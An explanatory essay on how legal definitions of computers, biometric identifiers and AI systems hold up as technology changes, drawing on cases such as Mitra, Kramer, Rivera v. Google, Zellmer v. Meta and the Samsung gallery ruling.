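# How statutory definitions of AI systems succeed or fail under technological change

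## What does a statutory definition do, and how does technology outrun it?

A statutory definition sets out what a word or phrase covers in a particular law. A company that wants to know whether a law on computers, face recognition or artificial intelligence (AI) applies to its product looks first at how the legislature defined those terms. The wording stays the same until the legislature amends it, but engineers keep changing the products. A definition drafted around the machines of one decade can miss those of the next. It can also come to cover many more products, as ordinary objects acquire features that once distinguished a special class of machine.

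*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft legislation, traces Congress's first legal definition of AI to a 2018 defense act. It reports that drafters often copy such definitions into laws with quite different goals, and may leave out the companion terms that limited the original. Most AI statutes are too new to have much of a record in court. Laws on computers, telephones and biometric data are older, so there has been more time for technology to change since their definitions were written.

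### What a definition does

A statutory definition imposes no duties by itself. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) distinguishes the clause that sets a law's scope ("this regulation applies to AI") from the definition that clause depends on ("AI means..."). Scope also has personal, territorial and temporal aspects, which determine who has duties, where, and from when.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking in the United States, shows how a definition works with a statute's other provisions. The act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* (2014), defines "computer" and prohibits certain acts, such as intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining certain information from it, or knowingly transmitting code and so intentionally damaging a machine. Separate subsections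 exempt lawfully authorized investigations by police and intelligence agencies and let victims sue the offender within two years, though not over negligently designed hardware or software. A new definition of "computer" would change the reach of both the prison terms and the civil suits, but legislators could also change the law's effect by amending a prohibited act or an exemption and keeping the definition as it is.

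The definitions of related terms matter as much, because AI laws often give different duties to companies that build a model, build a product on top of it or put that product to use. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no consistent line between an AI "model" and an AI "system". Where that line falls can decide who is held responsible. In a Chinese case they describe, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the application had led the model to produce the material.

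### The parts of a definition

Drafters build definitions from a few kinds of parts and usually combine several. The phrases in the table come from the hacking law, the 2018 defense act, and the definition of an "autodialer" (a machine that places telephone calls automatically) quoted in the Congressional Research Service briefing *Canons of Construction* (2025).

| Part | What it does | A real phrase | Source |
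|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Covers the named items and nothing else | "the term 'financial institution' means", then nine kinds of institution | U.S. Code |
| Open list | Gives examples and leaves room for others | "includes the following", then five descriptions of AI | Adams and colleagues |
| Catch-all phrase | Takes in unnamed items at the end of a list | "or other similar device" | U.S. Code |
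| Exclusion | Takes named items out | "such term does not include" | U.S. Code |
| Mechanism | Describes how a device or program works inside | "number generator" | Congressional Research Service |
| Function | Describes what a system does or what people use it for | "performing logical, arithmetic, or storage functions" | U.S. Code |
| Qualifier | Adds a limiting condition | "without significant human oversight" | Adams and colleagues |
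| Numerical threshold | Sets a measurable cut-off | "at least $5,000 in value" | U.S. Code |

A closed list needs upkeep because it excludes any new kind of thing until the legislature adds it. Congress added the list of financial institutions to the hacking law in 1986. In 1989 it deleted the entry for institutions with accounts insured by the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, and in 1990 it added the branches and agencies of foreign banks. Those amendments followed changes in banking, but changes in technology create the same burden. Illinois's biometric privacy law also relies on a closed list, in a field where the technology has changed much faster. A numerical threshold is easy to apply, but it often measures a stand-in for what worries the legislature. Recent AI laws, for example, use the amount of computation that goes into training a model.

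### How courts read definitions

Courts must follow a statute's definition of a term even if it departs from ordinary usage, a rule that the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* quotes from the Supreme Court. How much a definition covers depends largely on its verb. "Means" normally limits the term to what the text describes, while "includes" normally leaves room for things the text does not mention. For example, the federal hacking law provides that "State" includes the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and the term still covers ordinary states such as Ohio. Some definitions use "means" for the core and "includes" for additions that a reader might otherwise doubt.

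Lawyers usually interpret general words at the end of a list using the same-kind rule, or *ejusdem generis*. *Fun with Reverse Ejusdem Generis* (Wexler 2020) explains that in a provision covering "A, B, C, and any other Z", every item within Z must be of the same kind as A, B and C. Wexler's example is a list of apples, bananas, grapes and oranges that ends with a general reference to other food. Under the rule, that reference covers a pear but not a steak. The rule depends on the reader being able to tell what the listed things have in common, which may be harder with machines than with fruit.

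Courts also infer that a legislature that named some items meant to exclude the rest. According to the Congressional Research Service, this inference is strongest when the named items form an associated group or series, because a missing member then looks deliberate. The inference also applies to exclusions, so a law that removes three devices from a definition seems to leave all the others in. These rules are presumptions that a statute's text and context can rebut, and they sometimes conflict.

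The most important principle for laws about technology is that a statute's meaning is fixed at enactment but, as Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in Wisconsin Central v. United States (2018), "new applications may arise in light of changes in the world." The Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1937 tax on railroad workers' "money remuneration" covered stock options. Five justices held that it did not, because "money" in 1937 meant a medium of exchange and people do not buy groceries with stock. Electronic transfers of pay may have been rare in 1937, but they count as money today because they serve as a medium of exchange. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the term ambiguous and observed that what people regard as money has changed over time, from cowrie shells to, perhaps one day, Bitcoin. Both sides accepted that an old word can cover a new thing, but they disagreed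 about how general the old meaning was. Most disputes over applying old definitions to new machines involve the same disagreement.

A defendant can also challenge the definition itself as too vague. In a 1926 decision that Schuett quotes, the Supreme Court held that a law violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". European Union law has a similar principle of legal certainty. In criminal cases, courts can also apply a milder rule, lenity, which resolves real ambiguity in the defendant's favor. Neither the vagueness doctrine nor lenity helps much against a definition that is clear but very broad.

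### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers things that the law's purpose does not call for, and under-inclusive when it misses things that the purpose does call for. The two faults head Schuett's list of six requirements for a good legal definition:

- It should not be over-inclusive.
- It should not be under-inclusive.
- It should be precise enough to show clearly whether a given case falls under it.
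- People without expert knowledge should, at least in principle, be able to understand it.
- Applying it should take little effort and only information that is typically available.
- It should be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

Schuett derives the first four from higher legal principles such as proportionality and legal certainty, whereas practicability and flexibility are only good legislative practice. A court can therefore strike down a law for being vague, but no comparable doctrine lets it strike one down because the technology has changed.

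Existing definitions of AI do badly on this list. Schuett finds them over-inclusive, since a program that plays games can "achieve goals" but needs no regulation. Some are also under-inclusive: a self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians does not achieve its goals, so a definition that requires achieving them would not cover it. He also finds them vague, because many define AI by comparison with human intelligence, which is itself a disputed idea. He calls their understandability and practicability debatable. He thinks they clearly meet only the flexibility requirement, because some of them have lasted for decades. He concedes that the grading is subjective. Still, one would expect this pattern, because a definition general enough to survive new technology is also general enough to cover game-playing programs.

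No definition will fully satisfy all six requirements. A definition can reasonably be judged by whether it still covers what its purpose calls for, without causing too many disputes or needing constant amendment. The need for amendment matters less where an agency has the power to update the term.

### "Computer" since 1984

The hacking law's definition of "computer" suits the test well because Congress wrote it in 1984 and the amendment notes in the 2014 edition of the U.S. Code record no change to its substance. The law defines a computer as "an electronic, magnetic, optical, electrochemical, or other high speed data processing device" that performs "logical, arithmetic, or storage functions". The definition includes storage and communications facilities that work with such a device but excludes "an automated typewriter or typesetter, a portable hand held calculator, or other similar device".

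In 2005 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these words to an emergency radio system. Rajib Mitra, a graduate student in Madison, Wisconsin, had jammed the city's system on Halloween 2003. The system used a chip to assign conversations to open channels. Mitra conceded that the literal text covered him, but argued that Congress could not have meant a law on computers to cover radios, since that reading would make every cell phone and iPod a computer too. Judge Easterbrook (2005), in *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Rajib K. Mitra, Defendant-appellant*, agreed that Congress had never contemplated such a case. He held that this made no difference, because legislators know that new devices will come and draft in general terms for that reason. He also reasoned that the statute's exclusion of typewriters, typesetters and calculators showed that it covered other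 devices with embedded processors. He rejected Mitra's claim that he had lacked fair notice, since there is "no constitutional obstacle to enforcing broad but clear statutes."

Six years later the Eighth Circuit took the same approach to a basic mobile phone, in United States v. Kramer. According to FindLaw's *United States of America, Appellee, v. Neil Scott Kramer, Appellant*, Neil Kramer had pleaded guilty to taking a minor across state lines for criminal sexual activity, and had called and texted the victim on a Motorola Razr for six months. The federal sentencing guidelines prescribe a longer sentence when an offender uses a computer to facilitate this crime, and they use the hacking law's definition of "computer". The trial judge sentenced Kramer to 168 months and acknowledged that the sentence would have been 140 months without the enhancement, so treating the phone as a computer added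 28 months.

Kramer argued that a phone used only for calls and texts could not be a computer, and that the enhancement should require access to the internet. The court looked at function and reasoned that an electronic processor performs logical, arithmetic or storage functions whenever it does anything, including powering on or registering a key press. Prosecutors called no expert and relied on the user's manual and a page from Motorola's website. The court found that the call timer alone was enough to show that the phone performed such functions during voice calls, because the timer counted.

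The exclusion did not help him. Nothing in it concerned the internet, and the judges could not tell what made a typewriter "similar" to a calculator, but whatever it was, they saw little of it in a modern phone. The parties also disagreed over whether an electronic device had to be "high speed" to qualify. The court did not decide this, because modern phones process data at least as fast as desktop computers did when Congress wrote the definition. It admitted that a basic phone might not be a computer in everyday speech, and left any correction to Congress or to the Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines.

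Two parts of the definition had become outdated. The first was the exclusion, which covered certain office products of the early 1980s and "similar" devices, a word that means little once readers no longer know what feature the products shared. *When Is a Phone a Computer?* (Lundberg, 2013) suggests that the feature is storage, since some typewriters store one line and most simple calculators one number, while even the crudest phone keeps a call history and a contact list. This is a sensible reading, but the statute contains no such test, and a calculator with a large memory would be a counterexample. The second was "high speed", which had no number attached. It once separated fast machines from slow ones, but by 2011 a cheap phone could satisfy it.

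The functional core still covered every new kind of computing device, but it also covered too much else. The court quoted the law professor Orin Kerr, who listed coffeemakers, refrigerators, alarm clocks and children's toys among the things that now meet the definition. Lundberg adds cars with built-in navigation. The surrounding provisions kept most of this over-inclusion harmless. The sentencing enhancement applies only where the offender uses the computer to communicate directly with the minor or the minor's guardian, so a microwave oven will not trigger it. In Mitra's case, Easterbrook pointed to similar limits in the hacking law, which required the damage to be intentional and substantial and the computer to operate in interstate or foreign commerce.

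However, those limits applied to the offense of damaging a computer. The offense of obtaining information through unauthorized access has no $5,000 minimum in its basic form, and Congress kept widening the companion term "protected computer". Until 1996, the equivalent term covered computers used by the government or a financial institution, and computers involved in a crime that used machines in more than one state. Amendments in 1996, 2001 and 2008 extended it to any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, including some abroad. Kerr, quoted in Reason (2012), blamed amendments and technology together for turning a narrow law into a "breathtakingly broad" one.

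The definition of "computer" easily passes the test on coverage and amendment. It has gone three decades without a substantive rewrite, and there is no sign that it missed any computing device. Its effect on disputes is harder to judge, because many of them concerned other parts of the statute. Once nearly every machine counted as a computer, lawyers fought over what it meant to exceed authorized access to one, for instance when employees took client data from a system they had permission to use. The Supreme Court narrowed that phrase in Van Buren v. United States (2021), partly because the government's reading would have criminalized commonplace computer use.

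## How has a closed list fared in biometric law?

The federal definition of "computer" lasted because Congress described what a computer does, in words general enough to fit later machines. When Illinois set out in 2008 to regulate the body measurements that companies use to recognize people, its legislature instead listed those measurements one by one and added no catch-all phrase. Lawyers have since argued over how the list applies to photo storage, phones, virtual fitting rooms and software that takes notes in meetings.

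### The text of the Illinois act

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires a private company to give people written notice and get a written release before it collects their biometric data. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data and may not sell it. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one, or for their actual damages if those are higher. The act does not cover state and local agencies, so limits on police face recognition have to come from other laws.

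The act opens with findings that explain the legislature's concern. People can change a stolen Social Security number but not a fingerprint, and companies were already testing finger scans at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. The legislators also found that the full ramifications of biometric technology "are not fully known", yet they chose a closed list.

The list defines "biometric identifier", which "means a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint ...". The next five sentences exclude photographs, writing samples, tattoo descriptions, height and eye color, along with items such as donated organs, certain health-care data and X-rays.

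The act also covers "biometric information", which means "any information, regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared", that derives from a listed identifier and is used to identify someone. A company therefore can't escape the act by, for example, converting each fingerprint into a serial number. The definition excludes "information derived from items or procedures excluded under the definition of biometric identifiers". Those items include photographs, and Google based its main argument in the leading early case on this exclusion.

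The list of identifiers in the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* has not changed since 2008, although the legislature amended that definitions section in 2024 to let people sign releases electronically.

### From a photograph to a face template

Two photographs of the same person can differ a great deal in lighting, angle and expression, so software does not compare them directly. It computes a string of numbers from each face and compares the numbers. Nelson (2024), in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, an opinion for the federal appeals court called the Ninth Circuit, described how Facebook did this in Tag Suggestions, a feature that proposed names for the people in users' photos:

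1. **Detection.** The software looks for human faces in a photo and crops each one it finds.
2. **Alignment.** It centers the cropped face, turns it toward the front and scales it. This step sometimes fails.
3. **Representation.** It converts the aligned image into a string of numbers, which Facebook called a "face signature".
4. **Classification.** It compares the signature with stored face templates and proposes a name if one matches. It then deletes the signature, whatever the result.

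A face template is a numerical record that a company keeps to compare with new face signatures. Facebook created templates only for its own users, and it compared each new signature only with the templates of people who had turned on face recognition and were connected to the person who uploaded the photo.

Some software literally measures faces. Owners of Samsung phones alleged in a later case that Samsung's photo gallery recorded the length, width and spacing of features such as the eyes, nose and chin. A Facebook product manager, by contrast, stated that the company's face signatures contained no such distances and came from millions of pixel comparisons. The difference could matter because "geometry" describes a mechanism, so a company could argue that software like Facebook's does not scan face geometry. The Ninth Circuit accepted the product manager's description but decided the Facebook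 case on another ground.

### Is a scan of a photograph a scan of a face?

Lindabeth Rivera had no Google Photos account, but someone who did took about eleven pictures of her in Illinois on an Android phone, which uploaded them automatically. Rivera alleged that Google immediately scanned each picture, made a template of her face and used it to find other pictures of her. She sued together with Joseph Weiss, a Google Photos user who had taken about 21 pictures of himself.

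Google argued that the act covers only scans that a company makes in person. Its lawyers first noted that the act excludes photographs and information derived from excluded items. They then argued that the two definitions have a "careful structure" in which an identifier comes directly from a person's body and biometric information comes from an identifier. They said this distinction would disappear if a template made from a photograph could be an identifier.

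Chang (2017) refused to dismiss *Rivera v. Google, Inc*. The judge held that the templates, as Rivera and Weiss described them, were scans of face geometry and therefore on the list. The definition does not specify how a company must take a measurement. A fingerprint counts whether a clerk takes it in ink or a machine records it digitally, and a face scan likewise counts if it starts from a photograph or video. Chang also pointed out that advances in technology had prompted the act, so the legislature was unlikely to have tied it to one way of measuring.

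The "careful structure" argument failed because the legislature wrote "based on" into the definition of biometric information but not into the definition of biometric identifier. Chang also declined to draw any general lesson from the exclusions. Some are true exceptions, such as a face scan before reconstructive surgery, which the list would otherwise cover. Others, such as written signatures, seem to be there only for certainty, since the list would clearly not cover them anyway. He read the exclusion of photographs to mean that merely storing a photograph does not violate the act, but measuring the face in it is a separate operation.

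The opposite reading has respectable textual support. In ordinary English, a face template computed from a photograph is information derived from a photograph. The legislature excluded such information from one of its two definitions, but Chang's reading covers it under the other. Google also pointed out that the legislature had dropped references to "records" of biometric features and "facial recognition" from an earlier version of the bill. The only examples in the findings involve people who put a finger on a scanner, and a sponsor had justified the bill by citing the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, which ran fingerprint payments in shops.

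Chang found this history weak evidence, because the legislature might have dropped "facial recognition" as redundant, or because a "scan of facial recognition" makes no grammatical sense. His reading also gives some effect to the disputed exclusion, which would still protect a company that noted the hair color of people in photographs without measuring their faces. Google's reading adds an "in person" condition that is not in the text. It would also be hard to apply, because even a face scanner at a shop entrance has to capture an image before software can measure anything.

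The dispute resembles the Supreme Court's disagreement over whether stock options were "money". Google took "scan of face geometry" to mean an act of scanning of the kind familiar in 2008, while Chang took it to mean a set of measurements, however obtained. Proskauer (2017) noted that judges had already let two similar cases proceed, but had interpreted the statute much more briefly. Google asked for permission to make an immediate appeal on the point. Chang's view has since prevailed widely. When X, formerly Twitter, defended a case under the act in 2024, it did not dispute that a company can derive a face scan from a photograph.

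The list has also worked for products that nobody mentioned in 2008. Online shops now offer "virtual try-on" tools, which scan a customer's face through a camera and show how a product would look on it. The ISBA's *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, let users of Amazon's tool in the state sue as a class. The ruling did not decide whether Amazon had broken the law.

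Gunnar Optiks, which sells glasses to relieve eye strain from screens, did not deny that its try-on tool collected a kind of data on the list. It relied on an exclusion for information collected "for health care treatment". A trial judge dismissed the suit, but Easterbrook (2026) revived it in *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC*. Easterbrook, who also wrote the opinion on the jammed radio system, noted that Gunnar used the face data to show how the glasses looked, and that better-looking glasses are not medical treatment. He left open whether evidence might show that the tool improved the fit of prescription glasses. Old exclusions thus also create disputes about new products, but here the court could settle much of the argument by reading the ordinary words "for" and "treatment".

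### Must the data be able to identify someone?

The definition of biometric information includes the words "used to identify an individual", but the definition of biometric identifier does not. Plaintiffs have argued that the list therefore covers every scan of face geometry, whether or not the scan could be used to identify a person. Defendants answer that an "identifier" must, by the meaning of the word, be able to identify someone.

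Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photos of him. The trial judge in his case ruled for the company because it could not possibly obtain consent from every stranger in a photograph. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning because the act protects "a person's or a customer's" data, which must include the data of people who are not customers, and because Illinois courts apply clear statutory language even if the consequences are harsh.

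Facebook still won, because Nelson held that an item must both be on the Illinois list and be able to identify someone. He reasoned that the ordinary meaning of a defined term can limit its definition, and cited Bond v. United States, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat a woman who put irritant chemicals on a rival's doorknob as a user of "chemical weapons". The court also found that every item on the list is unique to a person. Under the same-kind rule, courts use such a common feature to interpret a catch-all phrase, but here the court used it to exclude some instances of a named item.

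The court then decided the case on the evidence. The product manager had stated that nobody could work backward from a signature to a face, that Facebook kept signatures for a fraction of a second, and that people without accounts remained anonymous to the company. Zellmer replied that a signature could predict age and gender. The court answered that knowing a person's gender only halves the pool of candidates, and that the software had wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman. The coordinates of a face in a photo did not reveal whose face it was, either. The court concluded that, "on the record before us," the signatures could not identify anyone.

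The opinion has two weak points. The panel refused to consider consequences when it interpreted "a person's or a customer's", but a few pages later it supported its reading of "identifier" partly by noting that Meta would not have to abandon key services. That reading also fits awkwardly with the inclusion of fingerprints on the list, since a stranger's fingerprint identifies nobody unless someone has a file to compare it with. The court allowed for this by saying that each item can identify a person "in the proper context". On that view, whether a string of numbers is an identifier depends partly on what other data its holder has. Facebook's software produced the same kind of signature for users and strangers, but it could name only people whose templates it had stored.

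Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, observed that the Ninth Circuit is not the leading authority on an Illinois statute, and predicted either a marked slowdown in such suits or a conflict between appeals courts. However, the Northern District of Illinois, a trial court in Chicago, had reached the same view of "identifier" in *Martell v. X Corp* four days before the Ninth Circuit ruled. The case concerned PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that X used to screen uploaded pictures for nudity and similar content. PhotoDNA computes a "hash", a numerical signature of an image, and compares it with other images' hashes to find copies. Mark Martell had uploaded a picture of himself, and argued that hashing any picture with a face in it must involve scanning the face.

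Judge Sunil Harjani dismissed the complaint because Martell had given no facts to support that step. A program can find copies of a picture without detecting that it contains a face. The judge contrasted an earlier suit over an AI voice assistant at McDonald's, in which the plaintiff had adequately alleged a voiceprint by claiming that the software extracted pitch, volume and duration and used them to identify individual customers. He added that a company could hardly notify people and obtain their consent if it could not identify them from its data. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar practical argument that week in Zellmer's case.

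A requirement that data be *able* to identify someone is easier to meet than a requirement that a company use them to do so. In an Illinois suit over Apple's Photos app, a trial court held in 2020 that the act applies if a company could use a face scan to identify someone, even if it never does. The Ninth Circuit later endorsed this reading in Zellmer's case. The Federal Trade Commission then made a similar choice when it wrote "can be used" rather than "is used" into its children's privacy rule.

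That choice worked against Meta in 2026. Delgado, an Illinois woman who had used audio functions on Facebook and Messenger, alleged that Meta had collected her voiceprint. In 2024 Judge Susan Illston let the case proceed, partly because of statements in a Meta patent. According to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*, she reasoned that a recording stops being a simple recording once someone could use it to identify the speaker. Meta then asked her to decide the case without a trial, arguing that it had never used the recordings to identify Delgado. She refused in a May 2026 decision, which she unsealed in June, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026).

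In the central passage, quoted by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, Illston wrote that actual use is not the issue because "BIPA applies if it could". Delgado had produced evidence that Meta could link recordings to users through their accounts and through systems that estimate likely matches. Meta also argued that a voiceprint requires enrollment, in which a person gives a voice sample under a known name, as customers of some banks do. Illston rejected this argument too, but declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

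### Can the rulings be reconciled?

The rulings agree on the legal test. Illston denied Meta's request for an immediate appeal because the Ninth Circuit had "already provided the controlling legal standard" in Zellmer, as quoted in MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). Much of the difference in outcome comes from the evidence. Zellmer did not have an account or a stored template, and the signature of his face existed only briefly. Delgado had an account to which Meta could link her voice, though so far she has shown only that there is a factual dispute for trial. Martell's claim failed at an earlier stage because he had not plausibly alleged that anyone had measured his face.

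The cases are harder to reconcile on *what* must be able to identify someone. In Zellmer's case the court examined a signature, a measurement that Facebook's software had already made. Meta said that Delgado's case concerned a raw recording. According to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026), Meta frames the question as whether a recording counts as a voiceprint simply because a company is technically able to convert it into different data that could, together with other data, identify the speaker.

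Meta has a point, because almost any clear recording can yield a voiceprint if a company has the right software, just as almost any portrait can yield a face template. If the ability to convert were enough, "voiceprint" would cover ordinary recordings, which the list does not mention. Photographs would be exempt only because the legislature excluded them by name, which it did not do for audio. Chang had assumed otherwise in Rivera's case, writing that a journalist who records a voice without generating a voiceprint does not violate the act.

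The cases are easiest to reconcile if the act requires a company to have taken a measurement of the face or voice that could identify a person when combined with the other data available to the company. Martell failed to show that a measurement was taken, and Zellmer failed to show that the measurement could identify him. Under this reading, Delgado would have to prove at trial that Meta did more than store her messages. Illston declined to draw the line, so she neither adopted this reading nor ruled it out.

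### AI note-takers

The uncertainty matters for AI tools that join online meetings, record them and produce a transcript showing who said what. Katelin Cruz sued one provider, Fireflies.AI, in December 2025. According to the *Fireflies.ai Complaint* (2025), she attended a virtual meeting that November hosted by an Illinois nonprofit with a Fireflies account. She alleges that the software analyzed her voice to distinguish her from other speakers and attributed statements to her, "thereby capturing Plaintiff's voiceprint". She also says she had no account, had not agreed to the company's terms and had never given written consent, as Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* (2026) recounts. Top Class Actions (2026) reports that Ethan Fricker filed a second suit against the company in Illinois federal court.

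Cruz's lack of an account is no obstacle under Zellmer, because the act protects strangers as well as customers. It is harder to say whether the software made a voiceprint. A program can separate the voices in one meeting and label them "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" without knowing who anyone is. If it does only that and then discards the measurements, they are much like Facebook's signatures. If it stores a numerical record of each voice and uses it to recognize that voice in the next meeting, the record works like a face template.

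Many tools will fall in between, because meeting software often displays participants' names, and a provider could link a separated voice to one of those names without comparing it with a stored voice. Illston's reasoning in Delgado's case suggests that such links could be enough, since she counted account data as a means of identification and did not require enrollment. Her ruling does not bind the Illinois court hearing Cruz's case. Barnes & Thornburg still advises employers to find out whether their transcription tools create voiceprints, and to get consent before collecting voice data that anyone could link to an individual.

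### The verbs around the list

Most of these disputes concern the noun "identifier", but the act also only regulates companies that are "in possession of" biometric data or that "collect, capture, purchase, receive through trade, or otherwise obtain" it. In 2008 the legislators were thinking of scanners that businesses ran on their own premises. Phones can now create and store face templates themselves, so it is less clear who is collecting the data.

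The Seventh Circuit addressed this issue in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*, decided on August 7, 2026. Samsung's preinstalled gallery app scans each saved photo for faces, computes a template for each face and groups pictures of the same person. The phone owners who sued alleged that they could not switch the feature off and that Samsung had "complete and exclusive control" over the data. They conceded, in effect, that the templates were on their own phones, because they alleged storage elsewhere only by inference.

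The court assumed "without deciding" that the templates were biometric identifiers or biometric information. The act does not define the verbs, so the judges used their ordinary meaning. The Illinois Supreme Court had already held, in a case about restaurant workers' fingerprints, that to collect, capture or obtain data means to gain control of it. Illinois courts also understood possession as control. The Seventh Circuit concluded that the owners had to show that Samsung controlled the data, but had shown only that it controlled the software.

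Trial judges had disagreed on this question. In the suit over Apple's Photos app, the judge who had read "identifier" broadly in 2020 held in 2021 that Apple could possess templates stored on a customer's device if only Apple could access them or disable their collection. A judge in a case against Microsoft held instead that selling a tool for scanning faces differs from doing the scanning. The Seventh Circuit preferred the Microsoft judge's view and found support in an Illinois appellate decision about Apple's fingerprint and face unlocking.

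Judge John Lee compared the phone to a camera lucida, an optical device that projects an image of a sitter onto paper for an artist to trace. An artist who keeps a portfolio of portraits has captured people's faces, but the maker of the device has not. Lee admitted that the analogy is imperfect. An artist decides whom to draw, whereas Samsung's app scanned every face in every saved photo, including those of friends and passersby. The ruling rested mainly on the owners' failure to allege that Samsung could access, modify or use the templates. They suggested that templates might be sent to Samsung's servers with backed-up photos, and cited a privacy policy under which the company "may collect" biometric data, but the court considered both arguments too speculative.

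The act failed to reach Samsung because of its verbs, not its list. The court's decision leaves open that a template on a Samsung phone is as much a scan of face geometry as one on Google's servers. But the act's verbs describe a company's relationship to data, and that relationship changed when processing moved onto the phone. A legislature can therefore list the right data and still miss a product because of the verbs it chooses. Whether this result is a problem depends on the act's purpose. The findings stress the danger of compromised biometric data, and a company cannot leak a database it does not have. The result does, though, leave people who object to face scanning itself unprotected.

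The ruling also gives companies a reason to design products differently. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) advises businesses to consider creating and storing templates only on users' devices, where the businesses cannot access them. The maker of an AI note-taker that ran entirely on a laptop could use the same defense, but the defense would be harder to use if the product sent voice data to the maker's servers. Cars may provide the next test. *7th Circ. May Seek Ill. Justices' Input In Hyundai BIPA Row* (Bott, 2026) reports that, at a hearing in February 2026, judges of the same court seemed to doubt that Hyundai controlled the data from cameras in its vehicles, and one suggested that the Illinois Supreme Court might have to answer the question.

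### What the list has cost companies

Companies have paid large sums to settle claims over items on the list. Facebook settled the Illinois claims over Tag Suggestions for $650 million, and Google settled claims over Google Photos for $100 million in 2022. Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), which opened another class action against Meta, cites a further settlement of $68.5 million over Instagram. A settlement is not a ruling on what a definition means, but companies with strong legal teams would hardly have paid so much if they had been confident that the act did not cover a template made from a photograph.

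The damages clause explains much of the pressure. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2023 that each scan of the same finger was a separate violation. Mondaq's *BIPA Alert Seventh Circuit Ruling Applies BIPA Amendments Retroactively* gives an example in which an employer could owe up to $5 million a year for one employee who clocks in and out by scanner four times a day. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same data by the same method, but it left the definition unchanged. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied this limit to cases already pending when the amendment passed.

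### Texas and Washington

Texas's Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act has almost the same closed list as the Illinois law, but it covers a "record" of hand or face geometry instead of a "scan". Google's argument in Rivera's case would be weaker under the Texas wording. Google had contended that "scan" suggests something done to a person's body and "record" does not, so a template made from a photograph fits the Texas term even on Google's reading.

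Only the state attorney general can enforce the Texas act, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. For years it drew much less attention than the Illinois act, but in 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion, which Loevy & Loevy describe as the largest privacy settlement any state had obtained from a company up to then. Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion in 2025, though that sum also settled claims about location tracking and private browsing. The two acts have similar lists, and both have led to very large payments under quite different systems of enforcement, which suggests that the wording of the Texas list had not limited the act's earlier effect.

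Washington's legislature excluded what Google wanted to exclude. Its 2017 biometric law leaves out photographs, video and audio recordings "or data generated therefrom". The law otherwise looks broader than the Illinois act, because it covers data from automatic measurements of biological characteristics, gives fingerprints and voiceprints as examples, and extends to "other unique biological patterns or characteristics".

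Those last words state expressly the exclusion that Google tried to infer from the Illinois text. A literal reading would exclude nearly every face template, because face recognition software works from photographs or video. It would also exclude most voiceprints, which software normally computes from recorded sound, even though the same definition lists voiceprints as an example. A court could try to keep voiceprints covered by distinguishing live measurements from those made from stored recordings, but Chang found the same distinction, between in-person and later scans, unworkable as a reading of the Illinois act. An open list therefore helps little if a broad exclusion removes data produced in the usual way.

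### What the Illinois list leaves out

A closed list can still apply when companies change how they measure a face, but it does not cover body parts or behaviors that it leaves out. Cameras can recognize some people by their gait, and software can recognize people by the rhythm of their typing. Neither is on the Illinois list, though both raise the legislature's concern, since people cannot easily change how they walk or type if someone copies the data. A company could identify shoppers by gait alone without the notice and consent it would need to identify them by their faces.

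Emotion recognition falls partly outside the act for a different reason. Software that infers anger or boredom from a face may well scan the face's geometry, which is on the list, but under the Ninth Circuit's reading the scan counts only if it can identify the person. A shop could design a system that estimates each passing customer's mood and keeps no data that could be used to recognize the customer again. A customer who objected would have no claim over the inference itself, however intrusive or inaccurate it was. Only an amendment could add emotion or gait to the list, and Illinois added neither when it amended the definitions in 2024.

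## Do "including but not limited to" and "such as" keep a list open?

Gait and typing rhythm fall outside the Illinois act because its legislature wrote a closed list. Drafters who want to avoid that result can present the named items as examples, using words such as "including but not limited to", or end the list with a catch-all phrase. Courts then accept that the list is incomplete, but they still have to decide what else the law covers, and they usually look to the examples to do so.

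### How examples limit general words

The Supreme Court treats "including" and "such as" as introducing examples. In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994), a copyright case about a rap parody, it held that the purposes Congress listed after "such as" were not the only ones that could qualify as fair use. It added that they give general guidance about the kinds of copying that courts and Congress had most often found fair. Listed examples can therefore guide how courts read a category without limiting it to those examples.

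Longer phrases may be more effective at keeping a list open. In 1995 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to apply the same-kind rule to a contract term containing "including, but not limited to", because those words plainly expressed a contrary intent. Other courts have applied the rule despite the phrase. One reason to do so is that a drafter who wanted the general term to cover everything could have left out the examples, so a reader may fairly assume they serve some purpose.

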